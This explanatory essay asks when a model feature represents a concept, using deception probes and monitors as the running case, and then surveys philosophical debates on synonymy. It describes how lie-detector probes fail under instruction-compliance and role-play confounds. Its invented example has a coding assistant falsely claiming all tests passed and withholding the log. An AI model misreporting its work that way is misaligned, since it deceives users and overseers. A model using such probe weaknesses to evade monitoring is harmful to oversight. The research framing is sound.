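# When does a model feature represent a concept? Criteria for treating different inputs as expressing the same concept

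## What it means to say that a feature represents a concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining what happens inside it. Much of the work on language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, studies features. A feature is a quantity that a researcher can measure inside the model for any input. Researchers typically report that a feature represents a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or deception. Developers would like to use findings about deception to detect, from a model's internals, when it is deceiving people who are using it. But a feature's accuracy in detecting deception can be judged only against a rule for which inputs count as cases of deception. Two inputs that count may look nothing alike, and researchers often leave the rule unstated.

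### Activations, features and monitors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of thousands of numbers that later layers take as input. Most of these numbers are hard to interpret individually, because one number often increases for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore tend to look at directions, which is how most features are defined. They choose a fixed vector and project the activation onto it, which gives one value that measures how far the activation points in that direction.

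There are two common ways to find a direction. To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs, labels each one (honest or deceptive, say), and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite every activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

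activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and the f's are the feature values, nearly all of which are zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. With a probe, researchers choose a concept and look for a direction that matches it. An SAE gives them the directions first, and they must then find a concept for each. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats these two tasks as the same relation approached from opposite ends, and warns that a unit may correspond to several concepts and a concept to several units.

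Labels for SAE features are usually written by another language model. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) is typical. It contains the ten texts on which the feature is most active, with the activation strengths, and asks for a description of the concept or pattern that the feature detects. The model's answer becomes the label. A label made this way describes only the feature's strongest activations, and leaves out both the weaker ones and any texts on which the feature should have been active but was not. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature is a mild case. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include references to other bridges and tourist attractions.

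A monitor is a detector that runs while the model is in use and flags cases for review, so it needs a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. The choice of threshold can greatly change how many cases the monitor catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports on a probe for falsification in the records of AI agents at work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it would score a random positive case above a random negative one about 98 times in 100. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the positive cases. With the threshold set for 1%, it caught 18.9%, about a third as many, although the direction in the model was the same.

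### Concepts, words and propositions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept. It defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. A concept need not have a name in any human language, and it is not the same thing as a word. The survey gives the example of "bank", which means a financial institution in one sentence and the side of a river in another. Different words can also express the same concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) treats "red" and the Latin "rubrum" as two symbols for one concept. The survey's definition of a feature therefore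 depends on what makes a concept the same across contexts, but Barez and colleagues add only that a concept should stay "sufficiently stable" from one context to the next, and they give no measure of stability.

A concept is also only part of a thought. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts from propositions and attitudes. A proposition is something true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, and on a standard view it is made up of concepts. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it or wanting it to come true. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And a system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out or have one as its goal. Similarly,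 a feature for the concept of deception could be active when a model plans to deceive a user, represents the user as deceiving it, or summarises a novel about a con man.

Chalmers thinks that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts than propositions, and that some SAE features may represent neither. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. A person can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, and perhaps a model can too, in which case the feature tracks a behaviour. Templeton and colleagues give a similar caution about their features for lying, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. Labelling a feature "deception" does not show which of these it tracks.

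The word "represents" also has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. By that standard, almost every feature represents many things. Chalmers explains that philosophers who want a stronger sense usually appeal to information (the state correlates with X under the relevant conditions), use (the state drives processing and behaviour directed at X), or both. The survey's definition of a feature requires both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out six levels of claim, from the lowest, that some decoder can extract information about the concept from the activations, to the highest, that the account of the feature predicts the model's behaviour in cases it was not fitted to. Papers do not always distinguish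 these levels. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as going beyond what the method had established.

### The claim stated formally

On any of the stronger readings, the feature must at least be active in the right cases. For a feature f and a threshold t, let F(x) = 1 if the value of f on input x is above t, and F(x) = 0 otherwise. F sorts inputs into two classes, and two inputs x and y fall together under F when F(x) = F(y). This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it is an equivalence relation. Every feature has such a relation, including a direction picked at random, so the fact that a feature sorts inputs is not evidence that it represents a concept.

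A concept C supplies a second sorting, with C(x) = 1 when x expresses C. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, set the matter up in much this way. They treat a concept as a function from inputs to the probability that the concept is present, and look for the concept whose function scores highest on some measure of similarity to the feature. With yes-or-no verdicts the claim becomes:

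**f represents C over a range of inputs R when F(x) = C(x) for the inputs x in R, up to a stated rate of error.**

Without R, the claim is either empty or impossible to verify, since no one can check all possible inputs, and two concepts that classify a small range of inputs identically may differ outside it. Barbiero and colleagues give a toy example with five objects, in which "zero" and "even" are true of exactly the same objects. Testing a feature on those five objects could not show which of the two concepts it represents unless a 2, which is even but not zero, were added.

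The same thing happens to real probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that in the data used to train many lie detectors, telling the truth goes together with complying with instructions. They built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer obeys it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 for telling true answers from false, where 0.5 is chance. The exception was a probe whose scores they describe as inverted. Most of these probes had done well on data where truth and compliance went together, but when the two conflicted, the probes' scores largely tracked compliance.

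The match between F and C has two halves:

- **Invariance**: F gives the same verdict on inputs that C treats as the same. The invariance error is the share of same-class pairs on which F gives different verdicts.
- **Discrimination**: F gives different verdicts on inputs that C treats as different. The discrimination error is the share of different-class pairs on which F gives the same verdict.

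Both errors follow from two more familiar rates. Let m be the miss rate, the share of inputs expressing C on which F does not fire, and a the false-alarm rate, the share of other inputs on which it does. If two inputs are drawn independently from those that express C, F fires on only one of them with probability 2m(1 − m). For two inputs that both lack C, the probability is 2a(1 − a). For one input of each kind, F fires on both or neither with probability a(1 − m) + m(1 − a). High invariance does not show by itself that a feature represents C, because a feature that fires on everything has m = 0 and a = 1, which gives it perfect invariance but a discrimination error of 100%.

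A feature can have low invariance and discrimination errors and still be a poor detector when the concept is rare. Yan and colleagues simulate a concept present in one input out of a thousand and a feature that fires on 5% of all inputs. The feature fires on 90% of the inputs that contain the concept and about 4.9% of those that don't. By the formulas above, its invariance error among true cases is 18% and its discrimination error is about 14%. It agrees with the concept on 95% of inputs, but the concept is present in fewer than 2% of the inputs on which it fires.

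*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) defines an invariant feature as one that is stable when the wording changes and separable when the meaning changes. Demonstrations tend to focus on stability. For example, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an "eye" feature that is active on mentions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in a typed smiley face, and on the lines of graphics code that draw an eye. This wide range of inputs supports stability, but testing separability would require checking whether the feature stays inactive on colons that don't represent eyes.

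In practice, researchers often start from an input on which the feature fires and then test the feature on a paired input. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures the share of firings that survive on a true paraphrase and the share that also appear on a paraphrase of some other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured the first share across languages. The study used SAE features that had labels describing content, such as "political leaders", and that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. At a late layer of Gemma 3 27B, these features missed an English rewording of the sentence 7.3% of the time and a Serbian translation 30.1% of the time. Some of that gap arises because Karne selected features that fired on English and Russian, but the gap could not be seen from the labels.

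### Similar is not the same

Invariance tests need pairs of inputs that count as the same, and the usual source is paraphrase. The trouble is that most paraphrases are approximate, and approximate sameness is not transitive. Consider this chain:

1. The manager hid the loss from investors.
2. The manager kept the loss from investors.
3. The manager did not tell investors about the loss.
4. The manager did not mention the loss to investors.
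5. The loss did not come up when the manager spoke to investors.

Most readers would accept each sentence as a fair rewording of the one before, even though the first accuses the manager of concealment and the last does not.

Suppose a feature for concealment correctly fires on sentence 1 and not on sentence 5. Then at some point in the chain it must fire on one sentence and not on the next. A test that counted neighbouring sentences as "the same" would record an invariance error there, and the feature could avoid that error only by treating all five sentences alike, which would mean failing to distinguish sentence 1 from sentence 5. So if the criterion is similarity above some cut-off, no feature can be both invariant and discriminating on a chain like this. Any feature that distinguishes the two ends of such a chain will therefore make some invariance errors in a paraphrase test.

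Numerical cut-offs allow the same drift. Karne screened paraphrases with a model that turns sentences into vectors, keeping paraphrases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and two such steps can add up to 74 degrees, a cosine of 0.28. Karne sensibly had native speakers check that each paraphrase kept the original meaning.

An exact equivalence would avoid the difficulty, though the philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could say what exact sameness of meaning is. Serbian offers something close to one. People write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) notes that a researcher can therefore change the script while holding the meaning exactly constant. This requires no similarity score. In Karne's test, the features still missed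 25.6% of cases in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic, and loose paraphrasing cannot explain the difference.

Even a perfect set of paraphrases would cover only part of a concept, because two inputs can express the same concept without meaning the same thing. "I never met her" and "the cheque is in the post" may both be lies, but neither is a paraphrase of the other. A feature could respond consistently to rewordings of the first and fail to respond to the second. Inputs with the same meaning can also differ in whether they are deceptive, because whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Two people can say the same sentence with the same meaning while one is lying and the other is honest. The input being classified therefore has to include the situation as well as the sentence.

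### Eight inputs and four criteria

Suppose a coding assistant has run a set of software tests, three of them failed, and the user asks how it went. The table lists eight inputs for a feature labelled "deception", most of them possible answers to the user, and sorts them by four criteria. Inputs with the same entry in a column count as the same by that criterion. Activation and effect depend on the model, so their entries describe an invented feature and model.

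| Input | Same activation | Same meaning | Same effect on the model | Same human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: "All the tests passed." | fires | all passed | goes on to withhold the test log | deceptive |
| Lie reworded: "Every test passed." | fires | all passed | goes on to withhold the test log | deceptive |
| Lie in Serbian: "Svi testovi su prošli." | silent | all passed | goes on to withhold the test log | deceptive |
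| True but misleading: "The last test I ran passed." | silent | last one passed | goes on to withhold the test log | judges split |
| News report: "Prosecutors say the firm faked its test results." | fires | firm accused of faking | carries on with the text | not deceptive |
| Actor's lines: "All the tests passed," says the crooked engineer in a play | fires | all passed | carries on with the text | not deceptive |
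| Honest mistake: "All the tests passed." (the log was cut short) | silent | all passed | hands over the log | not deceptive |
| Honest answer: "Three tests failed." | silent | three failed | hands over the log | not deceptive |

Eight inputs make 28 pairs, but only the lie and its English rewording are grouped together in every column. This is also the pair a researcher is most likely to try first. Sameness of meaning does badly here because it groups the honest mistake with the lie and leaves out the misleading truth. In the human column, the misleading answer belongs to no class until somebody adopts a rule for settling disagreements, such as a majority vote.

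Measurements on real features also show that a feature can activate on one concept and promote another in the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares what activates each of 215 SAE features with what the model becomes more likely to write when a researcher turns the feature up. The two did not express the same core concept for 70.7% of the features.

The news report is included because a detector meant for deception can easily end up detecting text about deception instead. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that earlier deception probes turned out to be tracking deception-related scenarios, negation, writing style and how probable the text was. Someone who looked only at the ten texts that most strongly activate a feature for deception-related scenarios could reasonably label it "deception".

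Researchers disagree about how to classify the actor's lines. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer, and they count a falsehood spoken in character as a lie because the reader meets the same false content either way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that fictional text should not count as false at all. The table follows the second view, and this choice affects how to interpret the experiments. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers under the same character prompt, one widely used type of probe fell from an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones. Somebody who thinks that actors do not lie could excuse the low ratings for the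 false answers, but the higher ratings for the true ones are an error on either view.

The honest mistake and the lie use the same words, so telling them apart depends on knowing what evidence the model had. A feature can in principle distinguish them, because its activation at a sentence depends on all the text before it, including the log. A judge who sees only the sentence "All the tests passed" can't, so judges need the earlier text too. When Anthropic assembled about 200,000 labelled examples of deception from eight families of models, it had a judge model review the candidates again with the complete facts, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

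## When two expressions mean the same: the dispute over synonymy

Almost anyone would agree that "All the tests passed" and "Every test passed" mean the same. Philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about what makes two expressions mean the same, without settling on one account. They produced several fairly exact criteria, but these criteria can classify the same pair of expressions differently.

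### Frege's test

In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege observed that two names can stand for one thing and still differ in meaning. "The Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" both name the planet Venus. Anyone can tell that the Evening Star is the Evening Star, but astronomers had to discover that the Evening Star is the Morning Star. Frege therefore distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing.

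The example suggests a test by which two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both can accept one and doubt the other. Rattan and Durand (2022), in *Mates and the hierarchy*, quote a version by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which it is enough that the person accepts one sentence and has no opinion about the other. Evans's version can only show that senses differ. Rattan and Durand add that two senses are the same if nobody could take conflicting attitudes to them "without irrationality or partial understanding".

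The exception for partial understanding causes a problem. A boy might think that a brother has to be older than you, and so accept that the new baby is his male sibling but deny that it is his brother. Most people would say he hasn't fully understood the word "brother", so his denial doesn't count. But if understanding "brother" includes knowing that it means "male sibling", they are assuming the synonymy in order to dismiss the evidence against it. If understanding requires less than that, a competent speaker might be able to doubt that all brothers are male siblings, and the two expressions would then differ in sense. Rattan and Durand connect this pair to an older puzzle, the paradox of analysis, in which a correct definition of a concept seems unable to tell anyone anything new. Applied strictly, Frege's test distinguishes senses so finely that no ordinary definition preserves them.

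So the test works best when nobody disputes that the doubter understands the words, as with the two names for Venus. It is less useful for showing that two expressions mean the same, because failing to think of a rational doubter doesn't prove that there couldn't be one.

### Quine's circle

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, discusses synonymy because he is examining analytic truth, which a statement is supposed to have by virtue of its meaning alone. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic because it stays true however one interprets "man" and "married", provided that "no" and "un-" keep their usual sense. "No bachelor is married" is not a truth of logic, but it becomes one when "unmarried man" replaces its synonym "bachelor". Explaining why the statement about bachelors is analytic therefore requires explaining synonymy. Quine limits the task to what he calls cognitive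 synonymy, which leaves out poetic quality and psychological associations. He thinks no two expressions are alike in those respects.

Quine begins with definition. A dictionary may define "bachelor" as "unmarried man", but the lexicographer is reporting that speakers already use the two expressions alike, and this report can't be what makes them synonymous. Scientists and philosophers sometimes define a word to improve on it, which Carnap called explication. Even then, the new definition has to agree with the old word in the contexts where the old word was already clear, so it relies on an existing sameness of meaning. Quine allows an exception for symbols invented purely to abbreviate a longer phrase. The inventor makes the symbol and the phrase synonymous, but few English words began that way.

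The next proposal, which goes back to Leibniz, is that two expressions are synonymous if one can replace the other in every sentence without changing whether the sentence is true. Easy counterexamples come from replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man", which makes the true sentence "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" false and does not work in "bachelor of arts". Quine is willing to set these aside by treating a quotation, or a phrase such as "bachelor of arts", as a single word whose parts cannot be replaced. He is more concerned that expressions with different meanings might also pass the test.

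Whether interchangeable expressions must mean the same depends on the language. Suppose a language has predicates, variables and basic logical vocabulary, such as "not", "and" and "all", but can't express what is necessary or what would have happened. Quine points out that such a language is adequate for classical mathematics and most of science. In it, any two predicates that are true of the same objects can replace each other everywhere without turning a true sentence into a false one. His example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one organ has the other, the two phrases are coextensive and therefore interchangeable in this language. But they don't mean the same, because they apply to the same creatures only because of a fact about anatomy.

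"Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are not interchangeable in a language that includes the word "necessarily". The sentence "Necessarily, all and only creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true. Replacing the second "creatures with a heart" with "creatures with a kidney" makes it false, since an animal could have had one organ without the other. The same kind of sentence stays true when "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor". Interchangeability in this language therefore guarantees synonymy, but only if "necessarily" applies only to analytic truths. To understand the word, one must already understand "analytic", which synonymy was supposed to explain. Quine calls the argument "not flatly circular, but something like it".

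Quine argues that two further attempts fail. The first uses an artificial language whose inventor writes rules listing its analytic statements. Quine replies that the list identifies which statements the inventor calls analytic but doesn't explain what calling them analytic means. The second attempt defines synonymy by evidence, so that two statements mean the same if the same experiences would confirm or disconfirm them. Quine objects that experience doesn't confirm or disconfirm statements one at a time. After a surprising observation, a person has to change something in their system of beliefs, but they can keep almost any particular statement by changing enough of the others.

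Quine concludes that nobody has drawn a boundary between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and that belief in one is "a metaphysical article of faith". His argument establishes only that "synonymous", "analytic" and "necessary" can be defined in terms of one another, and that he could find no way to define them without using any of these terms. He also says that, for most purposes, sameness of extension is the nearest thing to synonymy anyone needs.

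### Grice and Strawson's reply

Five years later, Paul Grice and Peter Strawson argued in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that Quine had confused a notion that lacks a definition with one that lacks a meaning. They noted that "true", "false", "statement" and "fact" form a similar group, as do "morally wrong" and "blameworthy". Hardly anyone can define the words in either group without using others from the same group, but few people think these words are meaningless.

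Grice and Strawson also argue that giving up synonymy has more serious consequences than Quine admits. They suggest, without offering it as an illuminating definition, that two sentences are synonymous if any true answer to the question "What does it mean?", asked about one, is also a true answer when asked about the other. If it makes no sense to say that two sentences have the same meaning, then it makes no sense to ask what either of them means, or to call a translation correct or incorrect. Quine does accept synonymy in one case, when someone invents an abbreviation for a phrase. But if he understands the relation between the two expressions there, it is hard to see why he can't understand the same relation when it arises from ordinary use. Grice and Strawson compare him to someone who understands the idea of one thing fitting another only when somebody made it to fit.

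These arguments are convincing against the claim that synonymy doesn't exist, but Grice and Strawson's argument from agreement is less convincing. They say that people who use the word "analytic" mostly agree about which statements are analytic, which aren't and which are unclear, even when the examples are new to them. They take this agreement as sufficient to show that the word marks a real distinction. However, they concede that philosophers who shared an attractive but mistaken theory of language might agree just as well. The word would then mark some difference between statements, though not the one its users had in mind. Agreement among judges is evidence that they are responding to something in common, but further evidence is needed to identify it.

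Grice and Strawson also explain logical impossibility informally, without starting from Quine's group of words. Suppose one person claims that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic, and another claims that a neighbour's three-year-old is an adult. Both insist that they are speaking literally. A listener would not believe the first claim but would know what could prove it true, such as the child explaining the theory. The listener would eventually stop understanding the second speaker. The first claim describes a natural impossibility and the second a logical one, and a pupil can grasp the difference just by knowing how disbelief differs from incomprehension.

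This method works well for clear cases, but whether a listener understands a claim also depends on what they already know. Someone in 1800 who heard that two people on different continents had just had a conversation might have wondered what "conversation" was supposed to mean. The claim contains no contradiction, so the method would have given that listener the wrong answer.

Grice and Strawson's last suggestion is a repair to the definition of synonymy in terms of evidence, though they say they have no wish to defend it in detail. If experience confirms a statement only against a background of other beliefs, then two statements are synonymous if the same experiences confirm both to the same degree whenever the background is the same. It is hard to say which backgrounds to allow. If the background includes the belief that hearts and kidneys always go together, evidence that an animal has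 a heart is equally good evidence that it has a kidney, so distinguishing the two phrases requires backgrounds without that belief. But if every background is allowed, one of them will include the belief that some bachelors are married, and on that background the same experiences will not always confirm "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is an unmarried man" equally. Excluding that belief as contradictory assumes that "bachelor" means "unmarried man", so the definition seems to lead back into Quine's circle.

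Their reply therefore gives good reasons to believe that some expressions are synonymous, but it doesn't give a way to decide whether two particular expressions are synonymous when competent speakers disagree.

### Sameness of structure

Rudolf Carnap, whose work Quine was criticising, had tried to make such decisions exact for languages with explicit rules. His *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) starts from state-descriptions. A state-description is a list that marks every basic sentence of a language as true or false, and so describes one way the world could be. Two expressions have the same extension if they in fact apply to the same things. They have the same intension if the rules of the language guarantee that they apply to the same things, whatever the facts are. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different intensions, because some state-descriptions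 include an animal with only one of the organs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces later theories of meaning, including Richard Montague's and David Lewis's, to Carnap's idea. Lewis credited Carnap with the plan of treating an intension as a function that determines an expression's extension. In the usual modern version, the function gives the extension in every possible world, so two expressions have the same intension if they apply to the same things in every world.

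Intensions are still too coarse to describe what people believe. All mathematical truths have the same intension, because they are true in every possible world. But a child can believe that 7 is greater than 3 without believing that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The problem also arises outside mathematics. "Three tests failed" has the same intension as "Three tests failed, and either it rained or it didn't".

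Carnap's solution was to compare how sentences are put together. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they have the same construction and each part of one has the same intension as the corresponding part of the other. "2 + 5 is greater than 3" contains a sum where "7 is greater than 3" has a single numeral, so the two are not isomorphic, although they are necessarily equivalent. The first is isomorphic to "II + V is greater than III", because the two match part by part.

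The logician Alonzo Church showed that the problem could reappear inside a single part. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, considers two predicates of positive whole numbers:

- P is true of n if n is less than 3.
- Q is true of n if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ.

Q is true of 1, since 1 + 1 = 2, and of 2, since 3² + 4² = 5². Fermat's last theorem states that Q is true of no larger number. Nobody had published a proof when Church was writing, so he supposed for illustration that Fermat had really had one. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so we now know that P and Q are necessarily true of the same numbers. Each is a single symbol, so Carnap's test allows either to replace the other. Yet a person could easily believe that some number has Q without having P, and could hardly believe that some number has P without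 having P.

Church proposed two changes to Carnap's criterion. Corresponding parts would have to be synonymous, which is stronger than having the same intension, and a single word could stand in for a phrase it abbreviates. He called the result synonymous isomorphism. Unlike Carnap's criterion, it separates P from Q and treats "fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days" as the same.

But the new criterion contains the word "synonymous". Church accepts that a language must come with rules about which basic expressions are synonyms. The inventor of an artificial language can write these rules, but for English Church had to make some up. He remarks in a footnote that dictionaries disagree about whether a fortnight is fourteen days or two weeks. He regards "fourteen days" and "two weeks" as different in meaning, and thinks people overlook the difference because everybody knows the multiplication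 table. So a comparison of structure can reduce questions about sentences to questions about words, but somebody still has to decide which words mean the same, and Quine's objection applies to that decision.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In 1950 Benson Mates published a short argument that any criterion of this kind would fail, even if it got the words right. He gave no example, but his fellow philosopher Hilary Putnam later supplied one. Assume that "Greek" and "Hellene" are perfect synonyms, and consider two claims:

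1. Whoever believes that all Greeks are Greeks believes that all Greeks are Greeks.
2. Whoever believes that all Greeks are Greeks believes that all Greeks are Hellenes.

Nobody doubts claim 1, but somebody might doubt claim 2, perhaps a philosopher wondering whether synonyms can always replace each other. So "Nobody doubts claim 1" is true and "Nobody doubts claim 2" is false. When the claims are written out in full, these two sentences differ only in that "Hellenes" replaces "Greeks" once, so exchanging two perfect synonyms has turned a truth into a falsehood. Mates pointed out that the argument works for any pair of different expressions and any definition of synonymy. Putnam concluded that if this is right, no two different terms are synonyms.

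Rattan and Durand, developing a remark by Saul Kripke, note that the argument only requires one person to believe, even wrongly, that someone else doubts claim 2, so no one has to be confused about the words.

Church answered with a translation test. His example is the sentence "The seventh consulate of Marius lasted less than a fortnight", and a second version that replaces "a fortnight" with "a period of fourteen days". German has no single word for a fortnight, so both sentences have the same literal translation, which uses *Zeitraum von vierzehn Tagen* (a period of fourteen days). The two longer claims about what people believe also share a German translation, so the report that Mates doubts one and not the other becomes a contradiction in German. Since it can't matter whether one reasons in English or German, Church concludes that Mates had no such doubt. He must have been doubting something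 about English, namely whether everyone who fits the description "believes that it lasted less than a fortnight" also fits the description with the longer phrase.

That is a good diagnosis of some such doubts, but it works only if the German sentence preserves everything in the English report. Suppose a pupil has picked up the word "fortnight" from novels and doubts that a fortnight is a period of fourteen days. A literal translation would have the pupil doubting that a period of fourteen days is a period of fourteen days, so any sensible translator would keep the English word and explain it. Church would say this shows that the pupil's doubt was about a word. Someone on Mates's side would say that ordinary reports of belief are often partly about words, and that a criterion for sameness of belief has to allow for that. The translation test can't settle the dispute, because the two sides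 disagree about what a translation of a belief report must preserve.

Rattan and Durand prefer to keep the synonyms and distinguish grades of synonymy. On Frege's theory, words that follow "believes that" stand for their usual sense instead of their usual reference, and they need a further sense to present it. A belief about a belief adds another level, and so on. "Greek" and "Hellene" could then share their ordinary sense but differ at a higher level, which would explain why swapping them is harmless in simple sentences but causes trouble in Mates's. The weakest kind of synonymy is sameness of ordinary sense, and the strongest is sameness at every level. Rattan and Durand leave open what a difference at a higher level amounts to in somebody's thinking, so their theory locates the difference without explaining much about what it is.

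### Goodman: no two terms have exactly the same meaning

Nelson Goodman had already reached Putnam's conclusion in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he regularly attended Quine's seminars on Carnap and the Vienna Circle as a graduate student, and like Quine he wanted to avoid appealing to meanings. In *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949), he tried to explain differences in meaning using only extension.

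The obvious obstacle to defining synonymy by extension is that "unicorn" and "centaur" clearly differ in meaning but have the same extension, since neither applies to anything. Goodman's solution was to compare the extensions of longer expressions that contain them. Unicorn-pictures and centaur-pictures do exist, and they are different pictures. He called the extension of a term its primary extension, and the extensions of compounds such as "unicorn-picture" its secondary extensions. On his account, two terms have the same meaning only if they have the same primary extension and the same corresponding secondary extensions.

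Very few terms could pass, and Goodman argued that none do. Pictures may not separate "bachelor" from "unmarried man", but descriptions will. The phrase "a bachelor that is not an unmarried man" describes nothing that exists, but it is a bachelor-description, just as a painting of a unicorn is a unicorn-picture. It is not an unmarried-man-description, so the compounds "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" have different extensions. Anyone can construct a phrase of this form for any two terms, so no two terms have exactly the same meaning.

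The conclusion may seem to depend on a trick, since the phrase that separates the two terms exists only because they are two terms. Critics have also attacked Goodman's account of compounds. He has to treat "unicorn-picture" as a single unbroken predicate, because it can't mean "picture that stands in some relation to unicorns" when there are no unicorns. But then a person who knew the words "unicorn" and "picture" would still have to learn "unicorn-picture" separately, and the same for every other compound, which would make the language impossible to learn.

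Goodman's positive proposal doesn't depend on the trick. He suggested asking how much, and in what ways, the meanings of two terms are alike, instead of whether they are the same. A statement such as "Bachelors are unmarried men" would then be more or less close to analytic. People already treat meaning this way when they accept one word as close enough to another for the conversation they are having.

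### Stimulus meaning and "gavagai"

Quine returned to the subject in *Word and Object* (1960) with a notion of meaning that could be defined entirely by observation. He imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known connection with any other. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses the translation "rabbit" and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether people assent or dissent.

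The encyclopedia article *Quine Willard van Orman* explains that a sentence's stimulus meaning for a person depends on which stimulations would prompt the person to assent to it. Quine's full definition also includes the stimulations that would prompt dissent. Two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for a speaker if they have the same stimulus meaning for that speaker. They are socially stimulus-synonymous if they are stimulus-synonymous for nearly every speaker of the language.

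The comparison needs to start within one speaker, because "Bachelor" can have different stimulus meanings for different people. The sight of a particular man's face might prompt one person to assent to "Bachelor" and another, who has never met him, to say nothing. But for each of them, the faces that prompt assent to "Bachelor" also prompt assent to "Unmarried man". The definition doesn't use necessity or analyticity, so it avoids the circularity.

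Stimulus synonymy is neither sufficient nor necessary for ordinary synonymy, however. A speaker who is sure that hearts and kidneys always occur together will assent to "There is a creature with a heart" and "There is a creature with a kidney" under the same conditions, so the two are stimulus-synonymous for that speaker. In another of Quine's examples, a certain kind of fly lives only near rabbits, and the local people know this. They may say "Gavagai" when they see the fly and a movement in the grass, while the linguist would not yet say "Rabbit". The stimulus meanings differ because the local people know more about rabbits, even if "rabbit" is the right translation.

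A more serious problem than either of these is that whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life. Somebody who points at one of them points at all three. "Gavagai" could therefore be a term for rabbits, for undetached rabbit parts or for rabbit stages, and people would assent to it on exactly the same occasions. Adding the number 2 was enough to separate "zero" from "even", but more observations wouldn't help here because every rabbit fits all three translations.

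The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same one as that. If the word means "undetached rabbit part", an ear and a foot are two gavagais, and if it means "rabbit", they belong to one. But to ask the question, the linguist must first translate "the same as", and the observations fit more than one translation of that phrase. The expression the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". Quine argues that, with suitable adjustments elsewhere, each competing translation will fit everything anybody says.

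In practice every linguist would write "rabbit". Quine accepts this as a sensible habit of translators but denies that it reveals what the speakers mean. Many philosophers have found this hard to accept, since it seems to apply to speakers of one's own language as much as to speakers of a foreign one. It is difficult to dispute the more modest claim that a record of what prompts a response can rule out many interpretations and still leave several that differ in meaning. This applies to a list of the inputs on which a feature fires as well as to the linguist's notes.

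### From coarse to fine

Nobody settled what synonymy is, but most of the proposals can be ordered by how much they require. The table starts with the coarsest criterion. The last column of each row gives a pair that the criterion in the row above treats as the same.

| Criterion | Two expressions are the same if | Treats as the same | Separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same extension | they apply to the same things | "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" | "bachelor" and "man" |
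| Same intension | they apply to the same things in every possible world | "7 is greater than 3" and "2 + 5 is greater than 3" | "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" |
| Same structure (Carnap) | they have the same construction, and matching parts have the same intension | Church's predicates P and Q | "7 is greater than 3" and "2 + 5 is greater than 3" |
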